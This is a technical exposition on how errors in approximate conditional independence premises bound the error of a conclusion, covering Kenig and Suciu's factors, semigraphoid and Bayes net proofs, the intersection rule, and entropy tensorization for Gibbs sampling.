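I(a₁a₂;b₁b₂) = I(a₁;b₁) + I(a₁;b₂|b₁) + I(a₂;b₁|a₁) + I(a₂;b₂|a₁b₁)

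Each of the four terms is at most the sum of the premises' errors, so the left-hand side is at most four times that sum. Groups of k and m variables produce k × m terms. Because k + m is at most n, the product is at most n²/4, which is Kenig and Suciu's first bound. This bound is conservative because it counts the whole sum once for each term.

Kenig's later proof handles conclusions of the form (a;B|C), which relate one variable to a whole group, without splitting the group. If the factor is 1 for all such conclusions, only the smaller group in a general conclusion has to be split into single variables, and the bound falls from k × m to k. For two groups of 500 variables, it falls from 250,000 to 500. If the premises' errors sum to 0.001 bits, the maximum error in the conclusion falls from 250 bits, which is half of the largest possible value for binary variables, to 0.5 bits.

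The induction resembles the one for two single variables. If the chosen premise has a on one side and some of B on the other, the chain rule splits those variables off from the conclusion, and part of the premise bounds their term. This leaves a conclusion about a and the rest of B, with a larger conditioning set. If a and all of B are on the same side of the premise, the proof enlarges the conditioning set with variables from the opposite side, as it did with u above. In both cases, each step leaves only one conclusion, and nothing already used as a bound is needed again.

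When both groups contain several variables, a single premise can split both. For example, it might put a₁ and b₁ on one side and a₂ and b₂ on the other. That settles the dependence between a₁ and b₂ and between a₂ and b₁, but leaves two conclusions to prove, one about a₁ and b₁ and one about a₂ and b₂. Both proofs may need the same remaining premises. Breaking up the smaller group avoids this problem but can multiply the bound by the size of that group.

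### Two cases where large groups cost nothing extra

A functional dependence has a factor of 1 however many variables it determines. An example is the claim that a customer number determines a name, an address and a telephone number. The error of such a conclusion splits into one term for a single determined variable u and another for the rest, written X:

H(uX|Z) = H(u|Z) + H(X|uZ)

Kenig and Suciu divide every premise in a matching way. One part goes into a list that implies Z determines u, and the other into a list that implies u and Z together determine X. The errors in the two lists add up to the original sum, so repeating the division for each variable never counts an error twice.

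Functional dependences can also be premises, because the error of each is the sum of the errors of two saturated statements. If R is the set of all variables other than X and Y, then H(Y|X) = I(Y;R|X) + H(Y|XR).

The other case requires the premises to be pairwise disjoint. Kenig and Suciu call two statements disjoint when one side of either statement lies within the conditioning set of the other. For example, (X₁;X₂X₃) and (X₂;X₃|X₁) are disjoint because X₁ is one side of the first and the conditioning set of the second. If saturated premises are pairwise disjoint, every saturated conclusion has an error factor of 1, even if it relates two large groups of variables.

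The proof uses an information diagram, a Venn diagram in which the area of each variable's region is its entropy and the area where two regions overlap is the information the two variables share. Areas can be negative. If A and B are fair coin tosses and C records whether they match, the region common to all three has an area of −1 bit, because I(A;B) is 0 and I(A;B|C) is 1 bit. Each conditional independence statement corresponds to a region whose total area is the statement's error.

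The regions of disjoint statements do not overlap. If the implication is valid, the premises' regions cover the conclusion's region, so the conclusion's error is the sum of the pieces inside it. Kenig and Suciu show that for saturated statements, the part of each premise's region outside the conclusion has a nonnegative total area. The premises' errors therefore add up to at least the conclusion's error. This argument fails when premises overlap, because an overlap may have a negative area.

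### Marginal premises

For premises without conditioning, such as (A;B), Kenig proves the same limits as for saturated ones but finds a useful premise differently. The proof uses the parity system from the previous section for the conclusion's variables and independent coin tosses for all the others. The conclusion then has an error of 1 bit, but any statement that leaves out at least one of the conclusion's variables holds exactly, because the remaining bits are independent. At least one premise must therefore mention every variable in the conclusion. This is true of every valid implication, whatever the form of its premises, so statements about pairs can never imply a statement about three variables.

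When the premises are marginal independences, Kenig also shows that one can delete from them every variable that is not in the conclusion. The shortened premises still imply the conclusion, and their errors are no larger. For example, if 10,000 measurements satisfy various marginal independences, a conclusion about five of them depends only on the parts of the premises that involve those five. The proof then splits the premises with the chain rule as before. The resulting factor is 1 when the conclusion relates a single variable to a group, and k when it relates two groups.

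### Does the factor have to grow for large groups?

Kenig and Suciu left open whether every implication from saturated premises has a factor of 1. Kenig's later paper lowers the upper bound but gives no example of an implication with a factor above 1, for either saturated or marginal premises. The bound may grow with k only because of the method of proof.

The smallest case in which one premise divides both groups supports this suspicion. Take the conclusion (a₁a₂;b₁b₂) and the premises (a₁b₁;a₂b₂) and (a₁b₂;a₂b₁). The premises are both saturated and marginal. The older bound gives a factor of 4 and the newer one a factor of 2. A direct calculation gives 1. The second law of entropy from the opening section, applied four times, gives

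- H(a₁b₁) + H(a₁b₂) ≥ H(a₁b₁b₂) + H(a₁)
- H(a₂b₁) + H(a₂b₂) ≥ H(a₂b₁b₂) + H(a₂)
- H(a₁b₁b₂) + H(a₂b₁b₂) ≥ H(a₁a₂b₁b₂) + H(b₁b₂)
- H(a₁) + H(a₂) ≥ H(a₁a₂)

Adding the four lines and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

H(a₁b₁) + H(a₁b₂) + H(a₂b₁) + H(a₂b₂) ≥ H(a₁a₂b₁b₂) + H(b₁b₂) + H(a₁a₂)

Subtracting twice the joint entropy from both sides leaves the sum of the premises' errors on the left and the conclusion's error on the right. The factor is exactly 1, since the two sides are equal when a₁ and b₁ are copies of the same coin toss and the other variables are constant.

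The extreme systems of the previous section cannot produce an error factor above 1. Among copies of a fair coin toss, and among random bits with an even number of ones, any independence between two separate groups has an error of either 0 or 1 bit. If the conclusion has an error of 1 bit, at least one premise must too, or the exact implication would be false. Combining several such systems independently does not raise the factor above 1, because the errors of the conclusion and of the premises both add across the parts. An example with a larger factor would need a less regular kind of dependence.

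Growth is unavoidable, however, if the conclusion is the joint independence of all the variables and its error is their total correlation. Guo, Yeung and Guo (2026), in *Characterizations of Conditional Mutual Independence*, study when one statement of joint independence exactly implies another. They note that such a statement is equivalent to more than one list of ordinary conditional independence statements. Without their extra conditioning variable, two lists for the joint independence of three variables are:

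- (X₁;X₂X₃) and (X₂;X₃)
- (X₁;X₂X₃) and (X₂;X₃|X₁)

The two lists are equivalent when all their statements hold exactly, but their total errors differ. By the chain rule, the errors in the first list sum to the total correlation, and those in the second sum to the dual total correlation.

When the second list is extended to n variables, X₁ is independent of all the others, X₂ is independent of the later ones given X₁, and so on. These premises are all saturated, and their errors still sum to the dual total correlation. For the 1,001 copies of a coin toss in the previous section, the first premise has an error of 1 bit and the others hold exactly, but the total correlation is 1,000 bits. By Han's inequalities, the total correlation is never more than n − 1 times the dual total correlation, so the error factor for this implication is exactly n − 1.

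These premises are also pairwise disjoint, so any single saturated statement that follows from them has a factor of 1. The factor n − 1 comes from total correlation, which is the sum of the errors in n − 1 statements that one variable is independent of the earlier ones. When the variables are copies of one another, each of these errors is a full bit.

The error factor can also grow with the number of variables when the premises are marginal. Suppose 1,024 variables are numbered in binary, with ten digits each. Each digit gives one premise, that the variables with a 0 in that position are independent, as a group, of the variables with a 1. The first premise separates the variables into two independent halves, the second separates each half into two independent quarters, and after ten premises all the variables are jointly independent. If the variables are instead all copies of one fair coin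 toss, each premise has an error of 1 bit. The premises' errors then sum to 10 bits and the total correlation is 1,023 bits, so λ is at least 102. With more variables, this lower bound grows as (n − 1)/log₂ n.

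## Does a longer proof mean a larger error?

The factors in the previous section hold for premises of particular forms. For other premises, one can turn a proof of the exact implication into an error calculation. In Kenig's form of the semigraphoid rules, symmetry, decomposition and weak union add no error, and contraction sums the errors of the two statements it combines.

The previous section ended with a small implication that can serve as a test. Its premises are (a₁b₁;a₂b₂) and (a₁b₂;a₂b₁), with errors P and Q, and its conclusion is (a₁a₂;b₁b₂). One proof runs as follows:

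| Line | Statement | Source | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (a₁b₁;a₂b₂) | Premise | P |
| 2 | (a₁b₂;a₂b₁) | Premise | Q |
| 3 | (a₁;b₂) | Part of line 1 | P |
| 4 | (a₁;b₁\|b₂) | Part of line 2 | Q |
| 5 | (a₁;b₁b₂) | Contraction of 3 and 4 | P + Q |
| 6 | (a₂;b₁\|a₁) | Part of line 1 | P |
| 7 | (a₂;b₂\|a₁b₁) | Part of line 2 | Q |
| 8 | (a₂;b₁b₂\|a₁) | Contraction of 6 and 7 | P + Q |
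| 9 | (a₁a₂;b₁b₂) | Contraction of 5 and 8 | 2P + 2Q |

The proof uses each premise twice and pays for it twice, so it gives a factor of 2. The true factor is 1. The proof pays the whole of P in line 3 and again in line 6, but those lines need different parts of the premise. By the chain rule,

I(a₁b₁;a₂b₂) = I(a₁;b₂) + I(a₁;a₂|b₂) + I(a₂;b₁|a₁) + I(b₁;b₂|a₁a₂)

The errors of lines 3 and 6 both appear on the right-hand side, so their sum is at most P. Similarly, the errors of lines 4 and 7 add up to at most Q, so the bound falls to P + Q.

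If a proof uses each intermediate result only once, the bound grows slowly, because c contractions can combine at most c + 1 uses of premises. But when both inputs of a contraction come from the same earlier line, the new bound is twice the bound on that line. Reusing results this way can make the number of times the bound counts a premise grow exponentially with the length of the proof. The largest such count at most doubles with each new line, so it is at most 2ᴸ⁻¹ in a proof of L lines.

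The bound may grow this way even when the actual error does not. From (A;BD|C), decomposition gives (A;B|C), weak union gives (A;D|BC), and contraction combines these two into (A;BD|C) again. This doubles the bound on the statement we started with. Ten such rounds take 30 lines and multiply the bound by 1,024.

### Rules for whole graphs

In *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, Wentworth and Lorell similarly track error through proofs in which every line is a Bayes net, again measuring each line's error as a KL divergence.

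Some of these proofs can be very long without increasing the error. In a Markov chain X₁ → X₂ → … → Xₙ, one can choose any other variable as the root and redraw the arrows to point away from it. Moving the root from X₁ to X₂ replaces P(X₁)P(X₂|X₁) with P(X₂)P(X₁|X₂). Both equal the joint probability of X₁ and X₂, so the full product stays the same, and so does the error. Reversing a chain of 1,000 variables takes 999 such steps and adds no error.

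Passing to a weaker graph is also free. Suppose that every distribution that fits a graph G also fits a graph H. Then no distribution has a larger error on H than on G. Wentworth's proof, in a comment on the post, starts from the factorization Q of a distribution P along G. Q fits G exactly, so it also fits H, and this allows the divergence to be split:

D(P‖Q) = error of H + Σ average divergence of P(Xᵢ | parents in H) from Q(Xᵢ | parents in H)

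The left-hand side is the error of G, and the terms of the sum are never negative. The argument depends only on the two graphs, so the number of steps between them doesn't matter. It covers adding an arrow or merging two nodes, as long as this creates no loop. It also covers every independence that d-separation finds, which agrees with Kenig's factor of 1.

The exact implication has to be correct. Wentworth and Lorell originally listed a rule that allowed reordering any group of nodes that are all connected to one another, but later withdrew it for groups with arrows coming in from outside. For example, reversing the arrow between X and Y in W → X → Y gives W → X ← Y, which requires W and Y to be independent. If W, X and Y are all copies of the same fair coin toss, they fit the original graph exactly but have an error of 1 bit on the new one.

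Errors add up when a proof combines several graphs. The Frankenstein rule builds a new graph by choosing, for each variable, which of the old graphs supplies its incoming arrows. The old graphs must share an ordering in which every arrow runs from an earlier variable to a later one. Otherwise, one could combine X → Y with Y → X, which both fit every distribution of two variables, and get a graph with no arrows.

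The rule has two versions:

- The simple version bounds the error of the new graph by the sum of the errors of all the old ones.
- The detailed version splits the error of each old graph into one term per variable, as in the opening section. For each variable, it counts only the term from the graph that supplied the arrows.

For the joint independence rule, the simple bound can be much larger than the detailed one. Let graph i leave Xᵢ unconnected and contain every possible arrow among the other variables, always from a lower number to a higher one. Its error is I(Xᵢ; the rest). Taking the arrows into each Xᵢ from graph i produces a graph with no arrows. The simple bound is the sum of all n errors, while the detailed bound includes only the term I(Xᵢ; X₁,…,Xᵢ₋₁) from each graph i. These terms add up to the total correlation. For 1,001 random bits with an even number of ones, the simple bound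 is 1,001 bits and the detailed bound is 1 bit. For 1,001 copies of one coin toss, the bounds are 1,001 and 1,000 bits, because the detailed bound includes the whole error of every graph except the first.

How much the detailed version helps therefore depends on how well one knows where the errors are. Suppose that 1,000 graphs over 1,000 variables each have an error of 0.01 bits, and each supplies the arrows for one variable. The simple bound is 10 bits. The detailed bound is 0.01 bits if each graph's error is spread evenly over the variables, but it is also 10 bits if each error falls entirely on the variable whose arrows the graph supplies. Someone who knows only the total error of each graph cannot rule out the second case.

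Tracking errors by variable also helps when all the graphs depend on the same approximation. Suppose that approximation adds the same terms δ₁,…,δₙ, which sum to δ, to every graph. The simple version then adds nδ to the error bound, while the detailed version takes a different one of these terms from each graph and adds only δ.

Wentworth and Lorell also have a rule for joining graphs that share only some variables. For example, a model of a control system and a model of its environment share the sensors and actuators. The error of the joined graph is at most the sum of the two graphs' errors and I(X;Z|Y), where X is the inside of the system, Y is the shared variables and Z is the rest of the environment. This last term is the error in assuming that the two sides interact only through Y.

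### Finding the best factor

A proof gives an upper limit on λ, and another proof may give a lower one. For implications that follow from the Shannon inequalities, a linear program finds the lowest limit. A linear program maximizes or minimizes a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to constraints on other weighted sums of them.

Here the unknowns are the 2ⁿ − 1 entropies of all non-empty sets of variables. The constraints come from the elemental inequalities, which require H(Xᵢ | the rest) and I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ|K) to be non-negative for every pair of variables and every set K of other variables. As *Extracting analytic proofs from numerically solved Shannon-type Inequalities* (2017) explains, every conditional mutual information is a sum of these quantities with non-negative weights, so the elemental inequalities imply all the other Shannon inequalities. There are 85 elemental inequalities for five variables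 and 11,530 for ten.

The program maximizes the conclusion's error over all polymatroids whose prem/ises' errors sum to 1. Scaling every entropy by a constant scales the premises' total error and the conclusion's error by the same constant, so this maximum is λ.

Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. In this case the dual is a search for a proof. It looks for the smallest λ for which

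λ × (sum of the premises' errors) − error of the conclusion

is a sum of elemental quantities with non-negative weights. *Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) also treats a proof as a list of weighted inequalities and defines its length as the number of inequalities in the list. A long proof of this kind can still have a small error factor, because the factor depends on the weights of the premises.

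The program becomes impractical for large n. For 20 variables, it has about a million unknowns and 50 million constraints. *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems* notes that the time needed to check a Shannon inequality is at most exponential in n, and that it is an open problem how this time depends on the size of the inequality's coefficients.

### Why the factor is finite

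For any number of variables, there is a finite list of basic polymatroids from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding. With three variables the list has eight entries, and all of them come from real distributions. They are enough to find λ for the example from the opening section, in which (A;B) and (A;C|B) imply (A;C):

| Basic system (other variables are constant) | Sum of the premises' errors | Error of the conclusion |
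|---|---|---|
| One variable is a fair coin toss (three systems) | 0 | 0 |
| A and B are copies of a toss | 1 | 0 |
| A and C are copies of a toss | 1 | 1 |
| B and C are copies of a toss | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C are copies of a toss | 1 | 1 |
| Two tosses and a record of whether they match | 1 | 0 |

In every row, the conclusion's error is at most the sum of the premises' errors. Both quantities are linear in the entropies, so this bound also holds for every combination of the rows, and λ is 1.

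The same reasoning shows that λ is finite for every implication that holds for all polymatroids. If the premises have no error in a basic polymatroid, the conclusion has none either, because the implication holds exactly. In every other basic polymatroid, the ratio of the conclusion's error to the premises' error is finite, and λ is the largest of these finitely many ratios.

Kenig and Suciu prove finiteness with a more general theorem about cones, which also shows where the argument fails for real distributions. With four or more variables, no finite list of linear inequalities describes the entropies that distributions can have or approach. The ratios can then grow without limit, as they do in the previous section's four-variable implication, which has no finite factor.

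### Premises that must count more than once

Kenig and Suciu at first conjectured that λ is 1 for every implication that follows from the Shannon inequalities. The counterexample they found has six variables and six premises:

- A determines Z, and so does B.
- A and B are independent given C, and also given D.
- C and D are independent given E.
- A and E are independent.

To show that Z is constant, the proof repeatedly uses the fact that if two variables both determine Z and are independent given a third, the third also determines Z. A and B both determine Z and are independent given C, so C determines Z. They are also independent given D, so D determines Z. C and D are independent given E, so E determines Z. Since A and E both determine Z and are independent of each other, Z must be constant.

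The approximate form of the observation is

H(Z|T) ≤ H(Z|R) + H(Z|S) + I(R;S|T)

To prove it, note that H(Z|T) is at most H(Z|S) + I(Z;S|T), and that I(Z;S|T) is at most H(Z|R) + I(R;S|T). Four applications give the bound:

- H(Z|C) ≤ H(Z|A) + H(Z|B) + I(A;B|C)
- H(Z|D) ≤ H(Z|A) + H(Z|B) + I(A;B|D)
- H(Z|E) ≤ H(Z|C) + H(Z|D) + I(C;D|E)
- H(Z) ≤ H(Z|A) + H(Z|E) + I(A;E)

Substituting each line into the later ones gives

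H(Z) ≤ 3H(Z|A) + 2H(Z|B) + I(A;E) + I(C;D|E) + I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D)

Kenig and Suciu use this inequality and prove it in nearly the same steps. The coefficients 3 and 2 are the number of times the proof uses the fact that A determines Z and the fact that B determines Z, respectively. *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems* gives each premise its own coefficient, which is more informative than λ alone. Here, an error in one of the independence premises counts once, while the same error in H(Z|A) counts three times.

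Kenig and Suciu checked by computer that neither the 3 nor the 2 can be lowered while the other coefficients stay the same. This leaves open whether a lower coefficient for H(Z|A) could be offset by higher ones elsewhere, which might bring λ below 3. The following polymatroid rules that out. Let B be a copy of Z, and give the sets of the other five variables these entropies:

| Size of the set | Entropies |
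|---|---|
| One variable | A: 4; C, D and Z: 3; E: 2 |
| Two variables | AE: 6; AC, AD, AZ and CD: 5; all others: 4 |
| Three variables | CDZ, CEZ and DEZ: 5; all others: 6 |
| Four or five variables | 6 |

These numbers satisfy all the elemental inequalities. Five of the premises hold exactly; for example, I(A;E) = 4 + 2 − 6 = 0. Only the premise that A determines Z has an error, which is H(Z|A) = 5 − 4 = 1. Since H(Z) is 3, λ is exactly 3 for polymatroids.

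No real distribution has these entropies, however. Zhang and Yeung found an inequality that holds for all distributions but does not follow from the Shannon inequalities. Applied to these variables, it says

I(A;Z) ≤ 2I(A;Z|C) + I(A;Z|D) + I(C;D) + I(A;C|Z) + I(C;Z|A)

In the polymatroid, the left-hand side is 2 and the right-hand side is 1. The factor for real distributions could therefore be lower than 3 in this example.

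A different implication, worked out here from the inequalities of an earlier section, needs a larger factor even for real distributions. If n variables are jointly independent, and each is a function of all the others, then they must all be constant. Take as premises that each Xᵢ is independent of the earlier variables and that the other variables determine it. The errors of the independence premises sum to the total correlation. The conclusion's error is the joint entropy, which the definition of dual total correlation and Han's inequalities bound:

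H(X₁,…,Xₙ) = DTC + Σ H(Xᵢ | the rest) ≤ (n − 1) × TC + Σ H(Xᵢ | the rest)

So λ is at most n − 1. Random bits with an even number of ones reach this limit. Any n − 1 of them determine the remaining one, and the only premise that fails is that the last bit is independent of the earlier ones. That premise has an error of 1 bit, while the conclusion's error is the joint entropy, which is n − 1 bits. With 1,001 variables, 1 bit of error in the premises can therefore mean 1,000 bits of error in the conclusion.

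The previous section's factor of 1 for functional dependences does not apply here, because most of the independence premises leave out some of the variables. The error still grows when the conclusion is about a single variable. We can add a variable that records the whole string, with the premise that the string determines it, and conclude that this variable is constant.

### How large can the factor be?

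Kenig and Suciu's general limit of (2ⁿ)! comes from the equations a proof must satisfy. In a proof, the conclusion's error equals a weighted sum of the premises' errors minus a weighted sum of non-negative quantities. This must hold whatever the entropies are, so the coefficients of each entropy must match on both sides. That gives a system of linear equations for the weights, in which every coefficient is 0, 1 or −1.

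If the system has a solution with non-negative weights, it has one that uses only linearly independent terms, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Cramer's rule gives each weight in that solution as a ratio of two determinants. The denominator is a nonzero integer, so its absolute value is at least 1. The numerator is a sum of fewer than (2ⁿ)! products, each equal to 0, 1 or −1, so each weight is less than (2ⁿ)!.

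The factorial ignores the fact that most of the coefficients are zero. Hadamard's inequality takes advantage of this. It says that the size of a determinant is at most the product of the lengths of its columns, where the length of a column is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each column here corresponds to one conditional mutual information or conditional entropy, which involves at most four joint entropies with coefficients of 1 or −1. Its length is therefore at most √4 = 2. If the proof has r terms, counting both the premises and the inequalities it uses, the numerator is at most 2ʳ, and so

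λ ≤ 2ʳ

A short proof therefore limits the factor, no matter how many variables there are. The limit doubles with each additional term, much as the bound in a semigraphoid proof can double with each contraction. But it is only an upper limit, and a long proof can still have a factor of 1.

A set of linearly independent terms can have at most 2ⁿ − 1 members, one for each unknown entropy. Hadamard's inequality therefore gives a general limit of 2 to the power 2ⁿ − 1, which is much lower than the factorial but still enormous:

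| Variables | Factor in the parity example | Limit from Hadamard's inequality | Kenig and Suciu's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 128 | 40,320 |
| 4 | 3 | 32,768 | 2.1 × 10¹³ |
| 5 | 4 | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 2.6 × 10³⁵ |
| 10 | 9 | 9.0 × 10³⁰⁷ | 5.4 × 10²⁶³⁹ |

Kenig and Suciu doubted that either their upper limit or their example with a factor of 3 was close to the true maximum, and Kenig's later paper still lists (2ⁿ)! as the general limit. For three variables, checking the eight basic systems is enough to find the maximum. Every error in them is a whole number of bits, so whenever the conclusion fails, the premises' errors sum to at least 1 bit. No conclusion can have an error of more than 2 bits, because none of the eight systems has a joint entropy above 2 bits. The largest possible factor for three variables is therefore 2, which the parity example reaches.

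## When does the error factor grow exponentially with the number of variables?

The finite factors so far belong to implications that hold for every distribution. Some useful implications hold only for a narrower class, and the argument for a finite factor does not carry over to them. The best known is the intersection rule:

(A;B|CD) and (A;C|BD) together imply (A;BC|D)

Under the intersection rule, if B adds nothing about A once C and D are known, and C adds nothing about A once B and D are known, then B and C together add nothing about A once D is known. The rule fails when A, B and C are copies of one fair coin toss, because B and C each make the other redundant but either one determines A.

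The rule does hold for strictly positive distributions, in which every combination of values can occur. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) notes that it also holds for continuous variables with a strictly positive density. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) surveys weaker conditions. The most useful one, in the case without D, is that a certain graph is connected. The graph has a node for each value of B and each value of C, and an edge joins b to c if the two values can occur together. By the premises, the distribution of A given both b and c equals its distribution given b alone, and also its distribution given c alone. A therefore has the same distribution given either of two joined values. If the graph is connected, A has the same distribution whatever B and C are, which is the rule's conclusion. Positivity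 is enough because it joins every b to every c, which makes the graph connected.

In a strictly positive distribution, the graph joins every b to every c. When the variables are copies of one coin toss, the graph has two separate pieces, one for heads and one for tails. Either B or C alone determines which piece the outcome is in, so A can depend on the piece without violating either premise.

With n variables, repeated use of the rule shows that if each pair of variables is independent given all the others, then all n are jointly independent. Applying the rule to the statement for Xᵢ and Xⱼ and the statement for Xᵢ and Xₖ removes Xₖ from the conditioning set of the first. Doing this for all choices of i, j and k completes one round, and after n − 2 rounds the conditioning sets are empty. Together, the rounds show that every pair is independent given any set of other variables, and joint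 independence then follows from the chain rule.

Although these premises are all saturated, the limits on λ for saturated premises do not apply because the implication does not hold for every distribution. For example, if n ≥ 3 variables are all copies of one coin toss, each pair is exactly independent given the rest, but the total correlation is n − 1 bits.

### Positive probabilities are not enough

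Even among strictly positive distributions, the rule has no finite λ. The core of Kenig's proof is a distribution of three bits A, B and C. They are all 0 with probability ½ − 3y, all 1 with the same probability, and each of the other six combinations has probability y. (Kenig's variables also contain some further bits, which make no difference in the limit.) The premises are (A;B|C) and (A;C|B), and the conclusion is (A;BC):

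| y | Sum of the premises' errors | Error of the conclusion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0256 bits | 0.975 bits | 38 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000655 bits | 0.99996 bits | about 15,000 |

As y goes to zero, so do the premises' errors, while the conclusion's error approaches 1 bit. The exact rule applies to each of these distributions because its graph is connected, but the connecting edges represent combinations that almost never occur.

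This example has only three variables, and the ratio grows because some probabilities become tiny. Even with a fixed amount of noise in each variable, the ratio can grow without limit as the number of variables increases.

### A hidden coin behind many bits

Suppose Z is the result of a fair coin toss. An observer doesn't see Z, only n bits that are copies of it, each wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Every string of n bits is possible, and whatever the other bits are, each bit has at least a 10% chance of being 0 and at least a 10% chance of being 1. This distribution therefore has none of the near-certainties in Kenig's example.

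Let R stand for all the bits except Xᵢ and Xⱼ. The two bits are independent once the coin is known, so they can share information given R only if R leaves some doubt about the coin:

I(Xᵢ;Xⱼ|R) ≤ I(Xᵢ;XⱼZ|R) = I(Xᵢ;Z|R) ≤ H(Z|R)

If the coin landed heads with probability p given R, its remaining entropy is at most 2√(p(1−p)). Averaging this over R gives

H(Z|R) ≤ Σ √( P(r|heads) × P(r|tails) ) = (2√(0.9 × 0.1))ⁿ⁻² = 0.6ⁿ⁻²

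because the sum over all strings r splits into one factor for each of the n − 2 bits. The error of each premise therefore shrinks exponentially as n grows.

The total correlation grows instead. The separate entropies sum to n bits. The joint entropy is 1 bit for the coin plus 0.469 bits of noise for each copy, minus the very small uncertainty about the coin that remains after seeing all the bits. The total correlation is the difference, about 0.531n − 1 bits.

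| Number of bits | Error of each premise is at most | Sum of the premises' errors is at most | Total correlation | λ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.017 bits | 0.76 bits | 4.3 bits | 5.7 |
| 20 | 0.00010 bits | 0.019 bits | 9.6 bits | 498 |
| 50 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ bits | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ bits | 25.6 bits | 9.2 × 10⁸ |
| 100 | 1.8 × 10⁻²² bits | 9.0 × 10⁻¹⁹ bits | 52.1 bits | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ |

For large n, each additional bit multiplies the lower bound on λ by nearly 5/3. Bounding each premise's error separately, instead of bounding their sum, changes λ by at most a factor of n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs, which is negligible compared with this exponential growth.

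The error grows because the induction applies the rule repeatedly. With no conditioning, two of the bits agree 82% of the time and share 0.32 bits of information. For n = 100, the error of the statement about a pair thus rises from less than 1.8 × 10⁻²² bits to 0.32 bits over 98 rounds. The error grows by an average factor of at least 1.6 per round, which would be harmless if the rule were applied only once.

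Boege's graph also shows this failure. Suppose A is one of 99 of the bits, and the other 98 are divided into two groups, B and C, of 49 bits each. The majority bit in B differs from the majority bit in C only about once in a trillion draws. The majority is therefore very nearly a common function of B and C, and A depends on it, even though strings with conflicting majorities keep the graph connected.

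The example matters for undirected graphical models, also called Markov networks. These are commonly built by joining two variables with an edge unless they are independent given all the others. Kenig considers omitting an edge whenever the conditional mutual information is below some threshold ε, as a program working from data must. For the 100 bits above, any realistic threshold removes every edge. Under the usual interpretation, the resulting graph implies that the bits are jointly independent, which is wrong by 52 bits.

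Other tests detect the dependence easily, and here it is enough to test a pair of bits without conditioning. Each bit shares about 0.53 bits of information with all the others together, so the errors in the premises of the joint independence rule sum to 53 bits, slightly more than the total correlation.

### Checking a distribution one variable at a time

The joint independence rule compares each variable's distribution given all the others with what it would be under independence. Its generalization replaces independence with any fixed model Q. Blanca, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling*, state it as an inequality that must hold for every distribution P:

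D(P‖Q) ≤ C × Σ average of D( P(Xᵢ | the rest) ‖ Q(Xᵢ | the rest) )

Each average is over the values that the other variables take under P. This inequality is called approximate tensorization of entropy. Its premises are that each variable's conditional distribution matches the model's, and its conclusion is that the whole distribution matches. The error factor is the constant C, which multiplies the sum of the premises' errors and depends on the model Q but not on P.

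If Q treats the variables as independent, C is 1. The joint independence rule is the special case where Q is the product of P's own marginals, and the same proof works here. The chain rule splits D(P‖Q) into one term for each variable given the earlier ones, and conditioning on the later ones as well cannot decrease any term. C cannot be lower than 1, because the two sides of the inequality are equal when P differs from Q only in the distribution of a single independent variable.

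When the variables interact in Q, conditioning on the later ones can instead reduce a term, because Q's prediction for Xᵢ then also changes with the later variables and may move closer to P's. Two distributions can therefore give different predictions for Xᵢ given the earlier variables but the same prediction given all the others.

The constant C determines how fast the Gibbs sampler is guaranteed to approach Q. This sampler, also called Glauber dynamics, is a standard way to draw samples from a complicated model. It starts with any values, repeatedly picks one variable at random, and redraws it from Q's conditional distribution given the rest. If the current values have distribution P, redrawing Xᵢ lowers the divergence from Q by exactly the i-th term of the sum above, so a random step removes on average at least a fraction 1/(Cn) of the remaining divergence. With 1,000 variables and C =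 1, a thousand steps reduce the divergence to at most 37% of its initial value. With C = 10²⁰, the inequality does not guarantee noticeable progress in any feasible time.

### Weak dependence keeps the constant fixed

A model with bounded interactions always has a finite C, but the easy bound on C is exponential in the total strength of all the interactions. *Approximate tensorization of entropy at high temperature* (Caputo, Menz and Tetali, 2014) first derives this bound by comparing the model with one whose variables are independent. For the earlier chain of 1,001 bits, in which neighbours match with probability 0.55, the bound is about 10²⁶¹.

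Better bounds use the fact that each variable depends only weakly on the others. *An inequality for relative entropy and logarithmic Sobolev inequalities in Euclidean spaces* (2012) gives an inequality of this kind for continuous variables. For variables with finitely many values, Marton (2015), in *Logarithmic Sobolev inequalities in discrete product spaces*, measures the influence of Xₖ on Xᵢ as follows. Change Xₖ, leave all the other variables as they are, and record the largest possible change in the conditional distribution of Xᵢ, in total variation distance. These influences form an n × n matrix. If its norm ‖A‖, the most by which it can stretch a vector, is below 1, then

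C ≤ 2 / ( α (1 − ‖A‖)² )

where α is the smallest positive conditional probability of any value of any variable given the rest. The number of variables does not appear.

In the chain, an interior bit whose two neighbours are equal matches them with probability 0.599, and one whose neighbours differ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Changing one neighbour therefore shifts the probability by about 0.1. Each bit has at most two neighbours, so ‖A‖ is below 0.2. With α = 0.401, Marton's bound gives C ≤ 7.8 for a chain of any length.

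Marton's bound gets worse when some values are rare, and for two-valued variables it is always at least 4, even if they are independent. The main theorem of Caputo, Menz and Tetali avoids both problems. It measures influence by the ratio of conditional probabilities instead of their difference, and its constant approaches 1 as the dependence vanishes. For a chain in which neighbours match with probability 0.51, it gives C ≤ 1.35, compared with 4.5 from Marton's bound. But its condition is stricter, and the chain with matching probability 0.55 does not meet it.

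Both conditions limit the worst-case total influence that each variable exerts or receives. Chen, Liu and Vigoda (2020), in *Optimal Mixing of Glauber Dynamics*, replace this with a condition called spectral independence. It uses a matrix of how much fixing one variable changes the probabilities of another when the remaining variables are free to adjust. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix must stay below some number η, even after fixing any set of variables at any possible values. If this condition holds for a model on a graph where each variable has at most Δ neighbours and every possible value always has a conditional probability of at least b, then C depends only on η, Δ and b.

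Chen and colleagues first use spectral independence to bound the divergence by the errors in the joint conditional distributions of random blocks, each containing a small fixed fraction of the variables. In a graph with few neighbours per variable, such a block mostly splits into small clusters with no edges between them. The errors within a small cluster are easy to bound by the errors of its individual variables. The resulting constant can be very large because η appears in an exponent, but it does not grow with the number of variables.

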